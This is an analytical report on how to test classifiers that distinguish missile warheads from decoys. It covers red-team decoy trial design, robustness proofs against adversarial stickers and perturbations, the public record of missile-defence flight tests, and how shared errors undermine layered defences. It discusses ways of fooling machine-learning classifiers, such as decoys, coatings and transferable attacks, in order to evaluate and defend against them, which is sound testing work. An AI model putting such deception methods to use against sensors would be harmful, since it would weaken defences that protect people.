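P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. Recording time and cost is sensible, because a weakness that takes a week to find is more dangerous than one that takes a year. But combining them with the damage can hide from a commander how much damage an attack does. With equal weights, a quick, cheap attack that slows the vehicle by only 10% (P = 0.9, T = C = 0.1) scores 2.7, while one that slows it by 90% but takes longer and costs more (P = 0.1, T = C = 0.6) scores 2.3. Publishing P, T and C separately would be better.

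Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. Public results from the exercises are hard to find. When they are released, they will describe how well machines drive and fly under attack, which is a different task from telling warheads or tanks from decoys. However, the way the teams are arranged would suit a decoy trial well.

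### How to run a decoy trial

Suppose an army wants to know how often dummies will fool a learned classifier that detects tanks in drone video. The trial should start with a written description of the opponent. For example, the red team might have a copy of the software, three months, $200,000 and permission to check 1,000 images against the classifier. A second red team could work with only public information. The difference between their results would indicate how much spying would help the enemy.

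The red team should answer to someone other than the developer or the programme manager, and its members should benefit when they find failures. Before the trial begins, the developer must freeze the software and must not see the new dummies. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 already provides for a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, and that agent could also keep the dummies locked away.

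The red team should vary the dummies systematically. If it builds them with four levels of heat and four kinds of surface, testers can see where the classifier's output changes, not just that one dummy failed. The test also needs real tanks at the same sites, judged with the same decision threshold, so that testers can measure misses as well as false alarms. Plain objects of the same size serve as controls, because a classifier that labels a tarpaulin as a tank has a more basic fault than being fooled by realistic dummies.

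Testers then need to score the best dummy on new flights. Suppose the red team builds 50 equally good dummies, each of which fools the classifier 20% of the time, and flies the drone over each one ten times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one dummy will fool the classifier five times or more by luck. Reporting that dummy's first score would make the classifier look worse than it is.

The drone's crew and the people who decide which flights count should be blind to which objects are dummies, and they should set the rules for excluding flights in advance. Shrestha and colleagues left three pairs of photographs out of their main result because the camera was too close, and one of those pairs contained the trial's only successful attack. They explained this openly, but a less careful team could use a similar exclusion to remove an embarrassing result.

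The report should then give a result for every type of dummy, as in this invented example:

| Type of dummy | Separate flights | Labelled a tank | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted canvas | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Inflatable | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Plywood | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| Plywood with heaters | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Red team's best design | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| All types | 300 | 30 | 10% |

As with the 20 kinds of decoy described earlier, the figure to plan for is the worst rate, 45%, rather than the 10% average. Even in the two cases where the measured rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

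### What a classifier proves by passing

Let T be the set of deceptions that the red team tried, and S the larger set of everything the enemy could build. Then

worst result over T ≤ worst result over S

A pass therefore limits the error rate only for the deceptions in T.

Choosing T by random sampling doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the red team can describe 10,000 possible dummy designs by their size, heat, shape and surface. Testers build 59 designs chosen at random, fly over each one many times, and find that none reliably fools the classifier. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 10,000 designs would reliably fool it. But the enemy needs only one design that works, and there could still be almost 500.

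A statement about effort is easier to defend. After a good trial, testers could report that a skilled team with a copy of the software, three months and $200,000 failed to build a dummy that fooled the classifier in more than 10% of flights. That is useful evidence about an intelligent opponent if the real one has similar skill and resources, which intelligence analysts, rather than testers, have to judge. The evidence also weakens over time, because the enemy can keep working after the red team stops. This is a good argument for the permanent organisation that JASON proposed.

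### What mathematical proofs add

Robustness proofs, the formal methods mentioned earlier, also cover changes that nobody thought to try, as long as they stay within a stated limit. For software that simply adds up weighted measurements, the proof takes one line. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and the opponent can change each measurement by at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

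With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.3, the score can change by at most 1.05. If an object scores more than 1.05 above the threshold, no permitted change can flip the answer. For a neural network, a program has to calculate such limits for every layer. They tend to become looser from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove that an answer is safe even when it is.

Some proofs can show that no sticker of a given size will change a classifier's result on an image, which a red team could not show however many stickers it tried. Suppose the classifier judges 100 small windows of the image separately and takes a vote, and a sticker of that size can touch at most 12 of them. At worst, the sticker switches 12 votes from "tank" to "truck", which cuts the lead by 24. If "tank" leads by 25 or more, the result stays the same whatever the sticker's pattern.

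Such a proof applies to one image at a time, so testers also need to report the share of images for which it succeeds. The proof guarantees that the answer won't change, but the answer may still be wrong. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, a second sticker or a fault in the camera. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) relays a similar warning from Brown and colleagues that real attackers aren't confined to the small changes many academics study.

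Robustness can make it harder to tell threats from decoys. Suppose a proof guarantees that a classifier will still call a particular tank a tank if each of the tank's measurements changes by up to 5%. The classifier will then also call a dummy a tank if all the dummy's measurements are within 5% of that tank's. To reject the dummy, it would have to respond to smaller differences, and an enemy could then try to hide a real tank by making equally small changes to it.

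## What missile-defence flight tests and simulations have shown

The longest public record of testing whether software can tell warheads from decoys comes from the American system that intercepts warheads in space, now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. In more than 25 years of flights, the testers chose the decoys and often gave the software advance information about the objects in the test. Most of that software either compared sensor data with predictions that engineers had loaded beforehand or has not been publicly described, so the record is only indirect evidence about neural networks. But testing a neural network for this job will depend on the same kinds of flights and simulations.

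### The sensor flight of June 1997

In the 1990s Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build the interceptor's kill vehicle. In June 1997 the Pentagon flew Boeing's infrared sensor past a group of objects in space without trying to hit any of them. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes this test, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A). The target missile released nine objects: a mock warhead, three lightweight warhead replicas, and five balloons in three sizes. The hardware that had carried them into space could also appear in the sensor's view.

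The sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds. Boeing's subcontractor TRW later ran them through its discrimination software on the ground. The software reduced each signal to a few features and compared these with reference data, which are predictions of what each object should look like at each moment of the flight. TRW had produced these predictions by running 1,000 simulations. The software then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The method resembles Silberman's, and nothing in GAO's description suggests a neural network.

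Officials had added the discrimination test just before launch, and the tools for it weren't ready. In the sensor, an obstructed gas flow left the detectors too warm, and a noisy power supply produced signals that looked like objects. These false signals occurred at more than 200 times Boeing's limit. GAO calls them false alarms, a term that here doesn't cover decoys mistaken for warheads. A Boeing engineer had to track the real objects by hand before TRW's software could rank them. A kill vehicle would have to do that tracking by itself.

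TRW reported in August 1997 that its software had picked out the mock warhead. In April 1998 the contractors disclosed in writing that this analysis had used only about a third of the signals. Project officials told GAO that they had heard about the limits in a conversation the previous August, but nobody could produce a record of it.

Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the software would have kept losing its tracks. The dispute was about the last few seconds. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in 1996 and who was suing the company, alleged that TRW left them out because the software had chosen a decoy. A review team said objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had excluded several seconds from before then. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past. When TRW analysed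 a few of the missing seconds, one decoy rose in the ranking, although the warhead stayed first. GAO could not establish which object would have ranked first if TRW had analysed all the usable data.

After the flight, TRW also changed the model that generated its predictions, and with the new predictions the software favoured the warhead more strongly. Correcting a model is a good use of an experimental flight, but IFT-1A had become training data for the new version, so only another flight could test that version.

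GAO found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, and thought the contractors' reports together gave project officials the information they needed. But it criticised the contractors for calling the test a "success" and the sensor "excellent" without defining either word. The Pentagon and the companies replied that the criticism was irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. That is a fair answer about TRW's software, but claims like the contractors' are hard to check for any design.

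### Reviews that relied on TRW's predictions

Two groups reviewed the software, according to GAO's companion report of the same date. Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the project office, checked the code line by line and ran it through 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. But Nichols gave the software perfect reference data every time, and the simulated threats were simpler than the nine objects in IFT-1A. Nichols had also planned to process the real signals from the flight, but said it lacked the resources. Its engineers thought the work would take two weeks once they had all the information.

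The other group, the Phase One Engineering Team, consisted of five scientists from federally funded research centres. They wrote their own version of the critical functions and got essentially the same results as TRW. But they used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations, so they would probably have reproduced any mistake TRW had made in either. GAO therefore concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim.

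The team called the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work if the objects didn't closely match the predictions. It expected success in the next flight test if the objects deployed as planned. They had not done so in IFT-1A, when one balloon only partly inflated and a replica moved unexpectedly.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, made the more basic objection that the objects in IFT-1A showed no differences the sensor could have used. Michael Munn, formerly Lockheed's chief scientist for missile defence, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably do look different in infrared, but that engineers may be unable to predict how. If Munn is right, a better sensor won't be enough, because engineers also have to specify which differences the software should use.

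### Two objects instead of nine

The Pentagon had planned to use the same nine objects in the first two intercept tests, but it flew only the mock warhead and one large balloon. An expert panel led by Larry Welch, president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, had wanted no decoys in the first tests, advising that hitting a warhead was difficult enough and that American programmes had not yet shown they could do it reliably. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle flew in the tests, wanted all nine objects and was confident of hitting the right one. Boeing and TRW had suggested four.

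The panel's advice was sensible, because engineers can find a fault more easily if they add one difficulty at a time. They would have learned nothing from extra decoys in the second and third intercept tests. The second, in January 2000, failed because of a blocked cooling line, and the third failed because the kill vehicle never separated from its booster.

A hit in a test that isolates functions is only weak evidence of discrimination. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001), in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program*, point out that the balloon was much brighter in infrared than the warhead, and that the defence had information beforehand on how each object would look. The first four tests also used the same flight paths, planned intercept point and time of day, with the sun behind the kill vehicle. In the first test, in October 1999, the kill vehicle misjudged its orientation and could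 not at first find the warhead. It found the balloon, steered towards it, and then detected the warhead close by. The Pentagon's testing office thought the kill vehicle would probably have found the warhead even without the balloon.

The warhead also carried a satellite-navigation receiver and a radar beacon, which led some critics to call the tests rigged. A radar in Hawaii tracked the beacon, and the defence used that track to decide when and where to launch the interceptor. The kill vehicle did not home in on the beacon. In the fourth test, in July 2001, the point of impact estimated from the track was about 400 metres from the actual one. Half a minute before impact, the balloon was 5.6 kilometres from the warhead, and the hardware that had released both was 1.8 kilometres from it. The interceptor was therefore heading for the warhead from the start, but the kill vehicle still had to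 identify the warhead with its own sensor, which it did 31 seconds before the collision.

The agency running the tests said it used the beacon because it had no high-resolution radar in the right place to track the warhead early in flight, and because its software could not yet plan a shot from the track of a whole group of objects. It also said the beacon recorded the warhead's true path, so engineers could check the other sensors afterwards. These are good reasons to carry a beacon, but they don't fully explain why the defence still used the beacon's data to launch the interceptor three minutes after the radar at Kwajalein had detected the warhead, as Gronlund and colleagues noted.

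By then the kill vehicle had hit the warhead twice in four attempts. Even if both hits had depended entirely on discrimination, a system guessing at random among the three objects would have had a one-in-nine chance of picking the warhead both times. Gronlund and colleagues accepted that artificial conditions may suit an early test programme, but they objected to politicians who cited the July 2001 hit as evidence that the technology worked and was ready to deploy.

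### Twelve successful tests in twenty

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) credits the midcourse system with "12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts" since 1999, but the test-by-test list below that figure has only 11 successes. A 2019 test in which two interceptors each scored a hit was probably counted as two successes, because the Missile Defense Agency (2018) had reported 10 out of 18 a few months earlier. If each test counts once, the record in 2021 was 11 out of 19.

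The system succeeded again on 11 December 2023, in a test that Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* describes. ExecutiveBiz's *Missile Defense Agency, Boeing-Led Team Conduct GMD Interceptor Test* reports that the target was an intermediate-range missile. That brought the system's record to 12 successes in 20 tests. The test appears to be the latest intercept attempt, since the system only simulated an intercept in fiscal 2025 and apparently no attempt has been publicly announced in 2026.

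A success rate of 60% from 20 tests is imprecise. To find the lowest true rate p that is reasonably consistent with the record, a statistician looks for the value at which 12 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(20, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʰ = 0.025, adding up the terms from h = 12 to h = 20

Here C(20, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the 20 tests succeeded. The lower limit is 36%. The same calculation for 12 or fewer successes gives an upper limit of 81%. These are the limits of a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the same calculation for parts of the record.

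| Tests | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, 1999–2005 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Operational designs, 2006–2023 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Latest four tests, 2014–2023 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| All | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |

The newer interceptors may well be better, but these results don't establish that. If the two groups of ten were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. Quoting only the latest four tests also means starting the count just after three consecutive failures.

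Even the interval for all 20 tests is narrower than it should be, because the formula assumes that every test had the same chance of success. Engineers changed the kill vehicle and booster over the years and corrected faults after failures. The early tests repeated one easy set of conditions, while later targets included an intercontinental missile in 2017. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) lists only one interceptor launch at night, in December 2002, and that kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. The overall success rate could be too low for the current hardware or too high for a real attack, and the test record doesn't show which error is larger.

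People also disagree about what counts as a success. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) counted eight successes in the first 17 tests, while the agency counted nine. With one fewer success, the interval for all 20 tests becomes 32% to 77%.

The agency also often combines results from different weapons. Its 2021 record starts with 92 successes in 112 attempts, or 82%, across four systems. THAAD, one of the four, hit its target in all 16 attempts listed. By the zero-failure formula, this shows with 95% confidence that THAAD's success rate was at least 83% under the conditions of those tests. These tests are not evidence about an interceptor that has to pick out a warhead much higher up, without help from air drag.

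More importantly, an intercept rate doesn't measure how often the system distinguishes warheads from decoys. In five of the eight failures, the interceptor never launched or the kill vehicle never separated, so the kill vehicle had no chance to choose a target. The agency attributes the other three to a cooling fault, a guidance error, and "kill vehicle and system sensor performance issues". The last description could include a discrimination mistake, but it is too vague to tell. The published list therefore contains no clear case of the system choosing a decoy, and it omits how hard the choice was in the successful tests.

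Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the agency's director, defended the 2017 test as realistic and said it replicated a threat the agency was worried about, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. He and the critics could both be right, because a test can accurately replicate one plausible missile without showing much about how the system would perform against a missile with different decoys.

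### What the Pentagon's testers say is missing

The fiscal 2025 assessment by the operational test office (DOT&E) reflects this narrow evidence. DOT&E judges that the midcourse system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", as long as all the supporting sensors are working. The public version doesn't define "simple" or give a probability of success.

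DOT&E finds that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have all covered too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, attack sizes and the debris left by earlier intercepts. This is partly because new threats still appear faster than the agency can build targets and models of them, and partly because the agency often designs a flight to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to resemble an attack. Flying one balloon in 1999 followed the same logic, but that logic is harder to defend for a system that has been on alert for two decades.

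When a kill vehicle destroys an object, the fragments spread near any warheads that are still flying. To assess the result and fire again, the defence's software has to find the remaining warhead among the debris. A test with one target and one interceptor ends before this problem arises. DOT&E reports that the agency's debris models still haven't been validated, and recommends collecting the data in realistic intercept flight tests before relying on simulations for an official assessment.

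DOT&E also wants people independent of the developer to accredit the agency's simulations. Each accreditation covers only a stated use, because a model might be accurate enough to predict when a radar will detect a missile but not whether the radar can tell the warhead from a balloon. DOT&E reports that independent accreditation has sped up but that significant gaps remain, including the lack of an accredited model of the Patriot system. The agency has stopped funding a planned simulation of the whole defence.

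DOT&E observed only five of the 22 test events it lists for fiscal 2025. It did not observe the flight test of 23 June 2025, described by Hair (2025) in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. The new radar in Alaska tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile for the first time. The midcourse system used the radar's data to simulate an engagement, but fired no interceptor. The published accounts report that the radar acquired, tracked and reported the target, but not how well it told the objects apart.

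### A classifier tested in simulation

The best recent example of a discrimination test involving machine learning took place in April and May 2025, when the Space Force's training and readiness command tested the upgraded early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, in simulation. The radar had received the Advanced Object Classification upgrade, the set of 37 algorithms described earlier. The test was meant to judge whether the radar was effective, suitable for its users and able to survive an attack. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test, and its public assessment gives no result, which makes this example one of the least informative.

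Simulation let the command run many attacks from different directions without launching a rocket, and include decoys that nobody has built. The command could also repeat an identical attack with the old and new software to see which did better. But the public documents contain no figures for how many objects the radar had to classify or how often it was wrong, and no indication of whether anyone independent had accredited the decoy models for this purpose. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software recognised decoys in general or only the ones its developers had already simulated.

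### How a flight checks a simulation

The Missile Defense Agency says its flight tests provide data to "anchor" its simulations. To do this, engineers fly objects whose shape, weight and materials they know, and record what the sensors measure. They then reconstruct the flight conditions, such as the viewing angle, the position of the sun and the temperature of the sensor, and run the simulation many times under those conditions. If, for example, 95% of the runs put a balloon's brightness between 9 and 11 units but the sensor measured 14, then either this was a rare case or something in the simulation is wrong.

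A mismatch between a simulation and a flight measurement is easier to notice than to explain. The balloon might have been warmer than expected or only half inflated, or the sensor might have been reading too high. Several different corrections could make the simulation match that one measurement, and most of them would give wrong predictions for the next flight. In IFT-1A the detectors were too warm, and Boeing's attempt to recalibrate them in flight using a star gave inconsistent results, so a mismatch could have come from the sensor as easily as from the predictions. Engineers should therefore check a corrected simulation by predicting the results of a later flight before it takes place, which is a much harder test than matching the data used to adjust it.

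Flight data are best at checking the physics, which is the same for everyone's objects. For example, a thin spherical balloon in sunlight warms until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs. If heat from the Earth is ignored, its temperature settles at

T = (αS/4εσ)^(1/4)

where S is the strength of sunlight, σ is a physical constant, α is the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs, and ε measures how readily it gives off heat. If α and ε are equal, the balloon settles at about 5°C. If the attacker uses a coating with an α twice as large as its ε, it settles at about 58°C and looks much brighter to an infrared sensor. An American flight can confirm that the formula works, but not which coating another country will choose.

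### Why more runs don't correct a wrong decoy

Engineers can run a simulation thousands of times, which makes its results look far more precise than those of 20 flights. The extra runs reduce only the error due to chance. If the simulated false alarm rate is f after N independent runs with one decoy each, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

The earlier classifier misses 5% of warheads and labels 5% of decoys as threats, with a separation k of about 3.3. The engineers could report a false alarm rate between 4.6% and 5.4% after 10,000 runs, and between 4.96% and 5.04% after a million.

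Suppose the enemy's decoy resembles a warhead more closely than the simulated decoy does, so that k is really 2. With the same threshold, the classifier still misses 5% of warheads, but it labels 36% of the decoys as threats. In an attack with 19 decoys, the defence would fire at about seven of them instead of one. Running the simulation more times would not reveal this, because every run would use the same wrong decoy.

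A single flight could reveal this discrepancy if the testers released ten of the enemy's real decoys. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would probably flag three or four as threats, whereas the simulation predicted none or one. However, it is difficult to obtain those decoys or an accurate description of them. Until testers can, engineers can vary the simulated decoy's size, coating and motion, and report how closely it must resemble a warhead before the defence fails. Intelligence analysts would still have to judge whether an enemy could build such a decoy.

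The same limit applies to Nichols, which recorded 45 successes in 48 simulated attacks. These attacks tested whether the software could recognise objects when its predictions were perfect, so running more of them would not have shown what happens when the predictions are wrong.

### The tests of 2026

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned shield of ground-based and space-based defences, held its first two large tests in 2026. On 24 June Hegseth announced that the first had been a "full mission success", with every threat defeated. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) quotes him saying that the system had autonomously targeted drones and cruise missiles. It is not publicly known whether its software used machine learning, how many targets there were or whether any were decoys. The number of targets matters because defeating five out of five, for example, would show with 95%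 confidence only that the success rate was at least 55%.

DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, as saying that the tests were meant to validate command software and new links between sensors and weapons. The tests again isolated particular functions, which is reasonable for a network that has to join weapons from several services. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year and said he wanted to find out where the system fails. Those tests depend on fiscal 2027 funding, which was uncertain in August.

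ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flights of prototype orbital interceptors should begin in 2027, and that a final test against a missile in flight should follow in 2029.

The midcourse system's replacement interceptor is still in development. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports progress in August after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months. Its designers are relying on simulations for now, but GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) warned that these don't fully represent how the military will use the interceptor.

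## Does adding layers of defence multiply reliability?

Golden Dome's planners don't need any single weapon to be nearly perfect. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* describes leaked presentations that show four layers of interceptors, one in space and three on land. A missile that gets past one layer still has to get past the others. Weiner and Rocklin already wrote in 1994 that defences of cities often have two or more layers, each thinning out the attack, because leakage, the share of real threats that get through the whole defence, has to be very low. How far extra layers reduce leakage depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

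### Multiplying the leaks

Let L₁ be the share of threats that leak through the first layer, L₂ the share of those that leak through the second, and so on. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely, total leakage is

L = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ

Three layers that each stop 80% of threats let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if they fail independently. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, uses the same formula for two layers that each stop 97%. Together they stop about 99.9%, and have roughly a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. But Wilkening says the formula holds only if common-cause failures, in which one fault or deception defeats several layers together, are negligible, and that there are "few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions".

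Suppose the three layers do share a weakness, and in 10% of attacks the enemy's decoys fool all of them. Each layer still succeeds 80% of the time on average, so it must do better than 80% in the remaining attacks. It succeeds in 0.8/0.9 of them, or eight in nine, and fails in one in nine. Leakage is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

That is 10.1%, almost 13 times the figure for independent layers. More generally, if each of m layers fails a share q of the time, and a shared error defeats all of them in a share c of attacks, leakage is

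L = c + (1 − c) × ((q − c)/(1 − c))ᵐ

The table applies this to layers that each fail 20% of the time.

| Attacks with a shared error | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Leakage can't fall below c, however many layers a government buys. With a 10% shared error, the fourth layer is almost worthless.

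The average also doesn't show how many warheads get through in the same attack. In an attack with ten warheads, the three independent layers let at least one through about 8% of the time, and more than one about 0.3% of the time. With the shared error, all ten get through 10% of the time.

### Why separate tests miss a shared error

Testers who try each layer on its own will see it succeed about 80% of the time whether or not the layers share an error. With more of these tests, they can measure the 80% more precisely, but they can't learn how often the layers fail together. They need end-to-end trials for that, in which all the layers face the same attack.

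If the shared error occurs in 10% of attacks, testers would need 22 trials for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The midcourse system took 24 years to complete 20 intercept tests of a single layer. The trials would also have to include the decoys that cause the error, in realistic proportions. Even then, testers might not recognise the error, because independent layers also have a 16% chance of all failing together at least once in 22 trials. To tell a shared error from coincidence, investigators would have to work out why each layer failed.

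Rarer errors take many more trials to find. Wilkening considers a two-layer defence of allied cities that is meant to have an even chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. The calculation is valid only if errors common to both layers occur less than about 0.1% of the time. Testers would need 2,302 trials for a 90% chance of seeing an error that rare at least once.

A live intercept also destroys some of the evidence, because if the first layer hits the warhead, nobody learns which object the later layers would have selected. Testers could avoid this by launching a target with decoys and not shooting at it. Every layer's sensors would observe the same objects, and testers would record which one each classifier selected. This would show directly whether the layers make the same discrimination mistakes, though not whether the interceptors would hit.

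### Four shots at one choice

The same multiplication appears in claims about firing several interceptors at one missile. Lewis and Postol examined a statement by Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, and concluded that the midcourse system's claimed effectiveness in the "high 90s" assumed four interceptors per missile. If the shots are independent, four interceptors that each have about a 58% chance of success would together have a 97% chance of stopping the missile, since 1 − (1 − 0.58)⁴ ≈ 0.97.

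But interceptors aimed at the same object all depend on one decision. Wilkening therefore writes the probability of destroying a warhead as

K = P × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where P is the probability of avoiding any failure that would spoil every shot, and n is the number of shots. Labelling the warhead a decoy is such a failure, because then nobody fires at it. If the classifier recognises the warhead 90% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, four interceptors destroy it 87% of the time. Forty would destroy it 90% of the time. If each of the four interceptors instead made its own independent choice, right 90% of the time, together they would destroy the warhead about 95% of the time.

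Real kill vehicles fall somewhere between these cases. Each makes the final choice itself, but vehicles of the same design use the same stored information and approach the same objects from a similar direction, so four vehicles' choices are probably closer to a single choice than to four independent ones. The American Physical Society accepts that repeated attempts could in theory make the defence more effective if failures are independent, but warns that they won't help if failures come from a common design flaw or an inability to pick out the warhead.

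Interceptors have had design flaws in common. Grego describes an interceptor test in the summer of 2013 that reportedly failed because of a battery problem. The agency said it would fix every interceptor, so the problem apparently affected all of them. It had not appeared in earlier, less demanding tests. Under the same conditions, all four interceptors in a salvo could have failed for the same reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) adds that one interceptor's presence may affect another's chances, which also breaks the assumption of independence.

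*Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) reports that the accepted limits for the reliability and safety of American nuclear weapons also assumed that items fail independently. Darby's team at Sandia National Laboratories extended the limits to cover failures with a common cause, because ageing can degrade many weapons in the same way.

### Where the layers connect

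Modern defences link their layers deliberately. Collins told Congress that the American command network let Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems in the Middle East fire at threats far beyond the range of their own radars. This gave each system more chances to shoot. But if two layers aim with the same radar's track and the track is wrong, both can miss. The midcourse system is especially exposed to this problem because, as the American Physical Society points out, it relies on a few large radars and satellites with little redundancy.

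Labels can spread errors in the same way. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time about both warheads and decoys. It is then 19 times as likely to label a decoy as a decoy as it is to mislabel a warhead as one. If three layers each examine an object independently and all label it a decoy, the combined evidence favours a decoy by 19³, or 6,859 to one. If two of them only repeat the label they received, the ratio stays at 19 to one. An officer who sees three matching labels needs to know how many came from independent examinations. Otherwise, a warhead with one wrong label could pass every layer without anyone firing at it.

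The Missile Defense Agency plans to combine identification features from all the services' sensors, Collins said. Passing on measurements is better than passing on only a label, because the next layer can reassess them. Pooling two sensors' measurements can also separate warheads from decoys better than either sensor alone, as the formula for combining them showed. But pooling may leave every layer relying on the same combined classifier, so that a new decoy that fools it fools the whole defence.

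Guam's defence may soon face this trade-off. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes a prototype battle manager that merges live data from the island's Aegis system and IBCS, the Army's command system, into one picture. The prototype examines hundreds of tracks and recommends a response to each threat. The company calls this AI, a term that could mean the software learned from data or that it follows written rules. A commander can coordinate weapons faster with one picture than with two, but may lose the warning that comes when two pictures disagree.

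Layers with separate sensors can still share errors through their training data. If two developers train on the same faulty simulation of a warhead, both classifiers learn the same mistake. Hiring a second company to build a different network may not help enough, because separately built networks can evidently have similar weaknesses. RAND's attacks on everyday photographs still mostly worked when the attacker had to develop them on a substitute network.

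An earlier layer can also make a later layer's task harder by filling its view with debris. The best public example is a test in March 2019, when the midcourse system fired two interceptors at one intercontinental-range target. They left just under a minute apart, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *What Did FTG-11 Actually Prove?* (2019). The Missile Defense Agency (2019) announced that the leading interceptor destroyed the mock warhead, and that the trailing one examined the debris, found no other warhead and struck the next "most lethal object". Defense Daily reports that the agency's director, Greaves, first told senators that the trailing interceptor had hit the biggest fragment, then specified that it had hit the object most closely resembling a threat.

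The result was useful because the trailing kill vehicle kept working among fragments and picked an object to hit. But the target carried no second warhead, so the test couldn't show whether the kill vehicle would have distinguished one from the debris. The test also didn't show what would have happened if the leading interceptor had hit a decoy.

Later layers also depend on kill assessment, the judgement of whether a shot destroyed its target. A defence can save interceptors by checking the result of each shot and firing again only if the threat survived. Suppose that three independent layers each fail 20% of the time, and that after each failure there is a 10% chance that the defence wrongly records a kill and stops shooting. These assessment errors raise the share of threats that get through from 0.8% to 3.0%.

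A discrimination error makes this mistake more likely, because destroying a decoy can look like success. The American Physical Society describes an experimental system of 22 infrared sensors on commercial satellites, which detect the flash of an impact but can't track objects. The system might be able to tell the destruction of a heavy warhead from that of a light balloon, but it is less clear that it could tell a warhead from part of a rocket. No test of the midcourse system has included the sequence of shooting, looking and shooting again.

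An attacker could also deliberately make several layers fail together. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create an ionised region more than 400 kilometres wide. Early-warning radars could not track objects in or behind this region, and kill vehicles might be unable to find warheads against its infrared glow. A cyberattack on the network could also affect several layers. DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole missile defence system against such an attack under realistic conditions.

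### What a different kind of layer adds

These connections weaken the case for layers but don't defeat it. In a 2015 operational test near Wake Island, an Aegis ship and a THAAD battery both engaged a medium-range missile. The ship's SM-3 interceptor failed early in flight, and THAAD hit the target, according to DOT&E. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense System Demonstrates Layered Defense While Conducting Multiple Engagements* (2015) presents the test as a demonstration of layered defence, and Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that helped plan the test, agreed that it showed the value of layers. The test did show that one layer can make up for a hardware failure in another, but the SM-3 failed too early to show whether the same decoy would have fooled both systems.

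Layers protect best against shared discrimination errors when they rely on different physics. Air drag strips out light decoys, so a defence that intercepts low enough doesn't have to recognise them by radar echo or heat. Interceptors in orbit could attack while the missile's engines are burning, before it has released any decoys. Radars and infrared sensors that watch from different angles also offer some diversity, as Wilkening notes, although an attacker may be able to fool both.

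The worked example shows how much this diversity can be worth. Keep two layers that share the 10% error, and replace the other with one in the atmosphere that still fails 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. Leakage becomes

(0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)²) × 0.2 = 0.022

or 2.2%, compared with 10.1% before. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would have reduced it only to 10.0%. A planner with money for one more layer should therefore ask what fools the existing ones before comparing success rates.

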